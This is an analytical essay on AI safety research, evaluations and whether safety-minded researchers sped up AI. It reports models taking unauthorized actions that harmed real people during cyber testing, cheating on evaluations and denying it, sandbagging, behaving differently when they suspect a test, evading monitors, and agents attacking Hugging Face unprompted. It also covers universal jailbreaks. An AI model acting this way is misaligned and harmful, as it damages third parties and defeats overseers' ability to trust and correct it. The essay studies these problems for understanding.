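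The British institute where Irving worked has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says companies have used the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The need for several hours of expert work will stop most people, but probably not a determined group. The Cognitive Revolution reported that the testers had never failed to find a way through.

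Testing has itself become dangerous. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its usual cyber safeguards off, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had resumed most of its testing, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

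The scores can also be too high or too low. A model can score too high by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports such cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the five models in one set of cyber tests would not admit to cheating when asked. A model can also score too low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, treats sandbagging as a problem for policymakers as well as developers.

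### Policies that tie safeguards to capabilities

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities protects people only if someone acts on the results. Under a safety policy, a company defines a dangerous level of capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which small groups of people without relevant expertise had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use the model with its safeguards removed. Plans made with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those made without it. The ratio is imprecise because so few people took part, but Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stronger protections, so it released Opus 4 with tighter security and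 extra filters. A company concerned only with its product would have had little reason to run the trial.

Companies write these policies and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A revised threshold may be more accurate than the old one, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a company revised it to correct an error or because a model was about to cross it.

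Shah, who leads DeepMind's safety team, doubts that companies should make firm commitments. In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in December 2025, he pointed out that researchers change their minds. Two or three years earlier, many wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so the models could help with alignment research. Many now want to remove such writing from the training data because it could teach a model how a malicious AI behaves and which safeguards to expect. A company that had promised to include it would now be committed to a bad idea.

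His example is a good argument against promising to use a particular technique. It is a weaker argument against promising to stop if no adequate technique exists, since that promise leaves researchers free to change their methods. Shah would rather have experts oversee companies than rely on promises, but those experts mostly lack the access and authority they would need.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

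A model's improved score on a safety test means little if models score higher on that test just by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, came up with the idea for the study.

They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each model they combined the 12 results into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much as possible of the difference between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For n models without ties, the formula is

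correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank in the same order on both lists, except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%. The correlation can range from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Pairs of ordinary capability tests averaged 67.5%.

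| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Is as confident as it should be | 20.1% |
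| GCG | Resists an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. A company could train a larger model, report higher scores for truthfulness and ethics, and call this progress in safety. More capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more about weapons, so developers have to address both problems deliberately. Hendrycks deserves some credit for publishing the result for ETHICS, a test he had helped create.

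The study compares models, while most researchers want to compare methods, so it doesn't show that half of safety research is worthless. Khan and colleagues, for example, used QuALITY for their debates, but they measured whether a debate helped the same judge choose better, and QuALITY's high correlation is irrelevant to that. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but warn that people tend to drop such rules once a test becomes popular. They also admit that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

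The study omits interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, and it could not cover company policies. Some of its 26 models were related, so they provide less evidence than 26 independent ones would, and all date from 2024 or earlier. A property that improves with capability can still be important. If larger models become more truthful by themselves, that is good news, and it frees safety researchers to work on something else.

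More recent research has found another way for safety scores to mislead. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that models trained on descriptions of evaluations and monitors scored as safer on benchmarks but also evaded the monitors. Comparing the scores with capability alone would not have revealed that the models' behaviour had got worse.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic published little about how the suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI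 is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly American levels within months.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signal for test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. This single result can't establish how large the problem is in other models, but it makes a perfect score harder to trust.

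Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Claude's constitution asks it to act as if the consequences may be real. But when *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British incident, Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Developers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model thought nobody would get hurt.

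If tests can't establish how a model will behave, developers have to monitor it in use. METR and Redwood found gaps in this monitoring at OpenAI. OpenAI has since extended it, but better coverage won't help if the monitors have less to read.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also state that "Alignment is not solved". Lindsey gives two examples of this weakening. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6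 Sol. These changes make interpretability more valuable, because developers may soon need to read a model's internal activity to learn what its written reasoning leaves out.

### Shah's case for company safety teams

Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical work that actually gets done to make AI systems safe. His reason is that a product like Google's Gemini is difficult to build. The model has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, and someone inside the company has to choose them and show that they won't break anything else.

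For this reason Shah's team increasingly needs people who will put an obvious measure into practice, more than people who will search for the best one and write a paper about it. He thinks outsiders should treat AI companies as if they were apathetic about safety, even though the companies do care, and give them exact instructions. In his view, Redwood's work on control, which distinguishes models a developer can trust from stronger ones it can't, has helped DeepMind more than any other outside research. He expects arguments of this kind to be the main case for using Gemini safely inside Google in the medium term.

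Shah has an interest in presenting company safety teams as important, and outsiders can't see most of the changes he has in mind. The Redwood example also shows that company researchers depend on ideas from outside. Still, his account fits the evidence from Constitutional AI and the British tests of safeguards, where research made a difference once a company had built it into a model or filter.

Critics of the cohort's research see no advance large enough to offset how quickly AI is becoming more capable. Irving's assessment, made while he was still at the institute, partly supports them. He did not expect current methods to achieve many "nines" of reliability (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three), and he thought developers would not know whether their plan was going to work until it had. He also thought the methods could all fail for the same reason, and adding more layers of protection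 helps much less if one fault can defeat them all.

Shah is more optimistic, partly because he thinks alignment research is so similar to capabilities research that AI will speed up both. A critic would see that similarity as the problem, and Ren and colleagues argue that some safety papers would pass for ordinary capabilities papers with a different framing and list of authors. Shah also guessed that monitoring of written reasoning would last another four or five years. The British results a year later make that guess look optimistic, though they don't refute it, since weaker monitoring can still be useful.

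The two sides also make different comparisons. Shah compares Gemini with the model Google would have built without a safety team, while his critics compare existing protection with the protection that more powerful systems will need. Even if a safety team makes every model safer than it would otherwise have been, each new model can still be more dangerous than the last.

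## Estimating what would have happened without them

Shah judges his team by comparing the world with one that lacks the team. The same comparison works for estimating how much the cohort sped up AI. The effect is usually smaller than the achievement suggests. If another company would have trained a model like GPT-3 a year later, the counterfactual effect of the people who built GPT-3 was to bring such models forward by a year.

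### Who is missing, and who takes their place

An assessor first has to decide whether to imagine the world without one researcher or without several. If any one of five engineers could have built a system, removing one changes nothing, so five separate estimates add up to zero, even though removing all five would have stopped the project. If the project needed all five, each gets credit for all of it, and the estimates add up to five times what happened. An assessor therefore can't simply add an estimate for Amodei to one for Tom Brown or Jared Kaplan.

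The estimate also depends on what the recruits would have done instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research, and that he was working on its risks by 2016. The recruiters did not bring him into AI, so without them he might have stayed at Google Brain and built large models there. Brown says that safety brought him to OpenAI, so he is more likely to have done something quite different without them.

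The last step is to ask who else would have done the missing work, and when.

### How much later GPT-3 might have come

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) estimates how early GPT-3 was, mainly by comparing it with the trend in computation used to train earlier models. The answer depends on the kind of rival considered.

| Assumed rival | Delay after GPT-3 | Where the figure comes from |
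|---|---|---|
| A developer that spends ten times what the trend predicts, as several had done | 2 months | Trend in training computation |
| Any developer that finds the scaling laws, or builds a model like GPT-3, without OpenAI's papers | 6 months (1–18) | Cottier's judgement |
| The field as a whole | 12 months | A remark by a researcher who had trained large language models |
| DeepMind, without GPT-3 to encourage it | 13 months (8–25) | DeepMind's actual date plus the time GPT-3 saved it |
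| A developer that spends only what the trend predicts | 25 months | Trend in training computation |

Cottier weighted the estimates of 2, 12 and 25 months at 50%, 20% and 30%, which gives an average of about 11 months, with a 90% range of 5 to 17. Cottier thought the range should probably be wider, since two of the three estimates use the same data. The average is also less steady than it looks, because the appropriate figure is near two months if one expects a rival to make a large bet and near two years if one expects caution.

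The figure for DeepMind combines two estimates. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of the same research, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 had saved DeepMind six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Without that knowledge, Gopher would have come about 13 months after GPT-3.

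But Geoffrey Irving, a member of the cohort, had brought the case for scaling to DeepMind. He told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, because they wanted to use them for alignment research, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". DeepMind's progress is therefore a fair comparison for a world without Amodei's group, but without the whole cohort, including Irving, DeepMind would probably have been slower.

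OpenAI might have built a similar model anyway, since Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever would still have been there. Suppose there was an even chance that they would have done so six months late, and that otherwise the world would have waited 13 months for DeepMind. The expected delay is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 13, or 9.5 months. If Irving's absence had pushed DeepMind back to 25 months, the expected delay would be 15.5 months. The even chance and the six months are invented, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on one person at another company.

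Rivals can also delay publishing their results. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine. If DeepMind had built a model like GPT-3 first, other companies might have learned later that scaling worked.

### The case that the cohort sped up AI

A forum essay from 2025 makes an unusually detailed case that the cohort did harm. Its author says that Anthropic's leading researchers acted in effect as "moderate accelerationists", who sped AI up while giving safety as their reason. The argument has five premises:

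- Amodei's circle led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3.
- No other company would have scaled language models so far so soon.
- OpenAI's papers and products showed competitors what to do.
- Anthropic then competed on capabilities when it could have held back.
- The safety research these people produced does not make up for the lost time.

The author acknowledges that this case is one-sided and omits many details of the safety research. The last premise therefore gets the least support, although the conclusion depends on it. The author also doubts that anyone can ever control general AI well enough to keep it safe. A reader who shares that doubt will give almost no credit to research on controlling it.

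The contribution statements support the claim about leadership for GPT-3, though the author concedes that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and that Radford jointly led it. The claim about other companies rests mainly on Karen Hao's reporting. Hao found that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computers and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders were not interested either, so researchers there had to find computers themselves. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project without saying exactly what it would be good for.

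Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley nobody else put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT. She also reported that in 2019 Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft with doubts about investing in OpenAI. That April a few OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough, and Microsoft's investment provided the supercomputer that OpenAI used for GPT-3. If the safety team had not helped to enlarge GPT-2, OpenAI might have lacked the computers for GPT-3 as well as some of the people.

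An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee did not have time to respond in detail, so the reply contains little that readers can check.

### Whether others would have scaled anyway

Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Google had far more computers than OpenAI. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, it announced a chatbot called Meena, which by Cottier's figures took about a third as much computation to train as GPT-3. Google's 2016 translation system had used more than 300 times the computation the trend predicted. The essay's claim that no other company was prepared to train language models on this scale is therefore too strong.

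Rethink Priorities reports that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build models like GPT-3, but were held back by uncertainty about how useful such models would be and how predictably scaling would improve them. This makes the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper more important, because they gave Google reason to believe that scaling would keep working. Members of the cohort led or guided the work behind both.

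Hao's conclusion is sound, but it covers only money. Companies built large models before ChatGPT, and Cottier counted nine that resembled GPT-3, from developers in the United States, Britain, Israel, South Korea and China. But all nine came after GPT-3, so they show how quickly other developers could follow, not whether any of them would have built such a model first.

A better reason to think that OpenAI would have kept scaling without Amodei is that Sutskever and Radford were interested in larger models independently of him. Without his insistence on a single huge model, OpenAI would probably have first trained one between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size. This suggests that his absence would have delayed scaling by months, or perhaps a year, but would not have changed OpenAI's direction.

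Falling costs limit how long any delay could have lasted. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a deliberate copy that Meta trained two years later. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the cost fell from about $49 million to $6 million. A company that would not risk $49 million in 2020 might well have risked $6 million in 2022.

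But some of that fall would not have happened without GPT-2 and GPT-3. Better chips, published methods and free software each explain much of it. Nvidia's Megatron code, which several later developers used, grew out of a model based closely on GPT-2. Meta's team also knew before it started that a model of this kind would work.

On this evidence, GPT-3 would probably have come six months to two years later without the cohort. The essay's guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years is for the whole company rather than the cohort alone. Elon Musk, Altman and others would have founded OpenAI whether or not anyone recruited Amodei.

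### How much of a delay would have lasted

A year's delay to GPT-3 would not necessarily have delayed the models of 2026 by a year. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so developers who started late could have scaled up faster. In OpenAI's early days, some people there gave this unused computing power, which they called a hardware overhang, as a reason to scale sooner. Paul Christiano thinks in hindsight that the effect was real. He guesses that if scaling had started more slowly, the harm from more abrupt progress later would have outweighed the benefit of extra years of safety research.

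The essay answers that the overhang depends partly on the scaling. Microsoft built more data centres because OpenAI needed them, and Nvidia made more chips because its customers wanted them. With less demand, fewer chips would have been available to whoever came next. Competitors can also use the overhang argument to justify any amount of haste.

The two sides are measuring different periods. Suppose the cohort brought GPT-3 forward by 12 months but, because of the overhang, brought dangerous systems forward by only four. The world would then have four fewer months to prepare, but safety researchers would have eight more months between the first useful language models and the first dangerous ones. The acceleration did harm if general preparation matters more, but may have helped if most useful research requires studying a capable model.

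Amodei takes the second view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of that time was like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is too dismissive of earlier work, including his own. He and Christiano developed RLHF on systems much weaker than those of 2023, and products were using it by 2022. Christiano's experience with debate fits Amodei's view better, because debate needed much larger models than Christiano had expected.

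Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued over estimates of 1 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT's effect on when general AI will arrive. Those estimates are not comparable with an 11-month delay to a single model, GPT-3, however much the overhang cancels out.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founding needs a separate estimate because the alternative was different. Without Anthropic, its founders would probably have stayed at OpenAI, gone to Google or started something smaller. Much of their work on capabilities therefore moved from one company to another, and Anthropic added a competitor with its own investors, staff and computers.

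Anthropic's founders justify the company by arguing that it improves its competitors. If the "race to the top" that Amodei describes is real, rivals should copy Anthropic's precautions, and there is some evidence that they did.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The organizers of Britain's AI safety summit then asked leading companies to outline similar policies, and OpenAI and DeepMind later published theirs. Both may have been responding to governments as much as imitating Anthropic, because Anthropic had been lobbying the British and American governments for such policies and Christiano had been arguing for them in public. DeepMind's safety team also had to persuade its own company. The cohort as a whole deserves more of the credit than Anthropic does, since its members worked on the policy at several of these organizations.

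Copying Anthropic's policy helps only if the policy is good. Siméon Campos, a specialist in AI risk management, complained that it left out core parts of ordinary risk management, for which international standards already existed. If governments would otherwise have required those standards, the wide copying of a weaker policy made things worse. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to stop training also gave rivals an excuse to weaken their own promises.

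There is at least as much evidence that Anthropic sped up competition. Someone who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the group felt it was "on a clock", because the scaling laws implied that each new model would cost more and that latecomers would soon be unable to compete. In 2023 the press obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July Anthropic offered a version of Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT, and in October 2024 it was the first to release a model that could operate a web browser by itself. The essay accepts that none of these was a major advance on the best existing systems.

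Some early supporters had expected more restraint from Anthropic. One forum member recalls telling several of its employees that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the most capable AI. The employees replied that the company had never explicitly committed to this, though it might have been the strategy a couple of years earlier. This account is second-hand, but it matches Anthropic's decisions to hold Claude back in 2022 and begin selling it in 2023.

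### METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed

By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI developers. Between August and October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

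The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

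Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computers between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This omission matters more for the cohort, because the division would have been good evidence on whether safety research grows along with the rest of the company.

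METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but measuring how much Anthropic sped up the whole field would require comparing the field with a version that lacked Anthropic. The figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, though this may partly reflect how different companies tune their models to tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that progress sped up on three of four measures across the industry, apparently because of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced. If OpenAI or Google would have matched each Claude model two months later, Anthropic directly advanced what AI could do by about two months, however fast its own scores are rising.

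That gap could become more important if AI keeps speeding up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on its report. More computation drives part of the progress, and AI help does not explain any increase there. To double the total, improvements in methods therefore have to come perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and computation matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour:

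speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

Making methods improve two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

These are rough numbers from a simple model, but if they are anywhere near right, a company with slightly better AI can use it to speed up its research and pull further ahead. A competitor at the front would then affect the pace of the whole field more than it did in 2021.

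### Amodei's calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic agreed to the first proposal immediately.

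A slowdown could add more time than the cohort's work removed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger. Even the higher estimates of how much later GPT-3 would have arrived without the cohort are no longer than that, and some of that delay would have been temporary.

So far Anthropic has committed to much less. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach a critical level, as Häggström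 supposes, the waits would add only 84 days in all.

Amodei presents the 14 days as a first experiment, and a company that waited much longer alone could lose its place to a rival. That is a reasonable defence, but it is also the reason given in the essay for distrusting the whole strategy. A careful developer that can slow down only as much as its competitors allow has limited power to make the race safer.

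The response from rivals is nevertheless the best recent evidence for a race to the top. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies backed Amodei within days. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) included Altman and Musk among them. In December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted to pace its work. Endorsements are easy to make, though, and the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI its own reasons to sound cautious.

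Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to that concern. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

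### Effects that do not depend on speed

Some arguments for the recruitment would hold even if it had made AI arrive sooner, including one about who works at the laboratories. Suppose a company could have replaced a safety-minded engineer with someone 90% as productive. The recruit adds only a tenth of an engineer's work to capabilities, but the company gains the full difference in how the two would react to a dangerous model. If everyone who worried about AI refused such jobs, the laboratories would be staffed by people who worried less. The argument works well for ordinary engineers, but less well for Amodei, who was much harder to replace, and for anyone whose employer ignores their advice.

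Governments also listen to people who run leading companies. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause, and no leading company stopped, but Amodei's appeal drew support from his main competitors. Governments also listen, however, when a company asks for weaker rules. In 2024 Anthropic opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over poor precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic preferred to make companies liable after a catastrophe. It cautiously supported an amended version, which the governor vetoed. By June 2026 Amodei had concluded, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the modest policies Anthropic had sought until then were not enough.

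The founders' pledges, worth about $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's listing, should also count only to the extent that they exceed what safety would have received without the company. Investors would have put much of the same money into other AI companies, whose owners might have given less of it to safety. The difference could still be enormous by the field's standards, provided the founders keep their promises and the money arrives early enough to be useful.

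The drawback is that there are more developers. A company with a six-month lead can stop for six months without losing its place, but if a new competitor is one month behind, it can stop for only one. The essay describes a pattern in which people worried about safety backed DeepMind, then helped to found OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, and then founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each company may have been more careful than the one it was meant to correct, but together they left less time for any of them to stop. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI might have had a longer lead, but Altman would have decided how to use it.

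### Tallinn's reply

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, replied to the essay in its comments. He wrote that critics who ask why he invests in AI if it worries him usually imply, in his view wrongly, that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. He argued that well-known founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most of the alternatives he can imagine, venture capital firms would have financed Anthropic from the start, perhaps on better terms for the founders. He believes the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy.

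That argument is persuasive about the money, since other people who left OpenAI found investors easily and Anthropic soon found many more of its own. It is less persuasive about reputation, because Tallinn was a long-standing donor to AI safety and his investment was a sign to other people worried about AI that Anthropic deserved their help. He accepted that Anthropic might have found early recruitment easier because it could point to such investors, and said he had hesitated because he risked seeming to approve.

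He also conceded that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which roughly tells people to choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Each safety-minded investor may be right that refusing alone would change nothing, but if they all reason that way, they all invest, and the company gains an endorsement that venture capitalists could not have given it.

Tallinn mentioned Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he had not relied on that theory and suspected that very few people reason alike enough for it to apply. He had declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

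Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments would earn the most. When he tried to imagine a world in which he had refused to invest, he did not find it obviously better, though he said the difference might not be visible yet.
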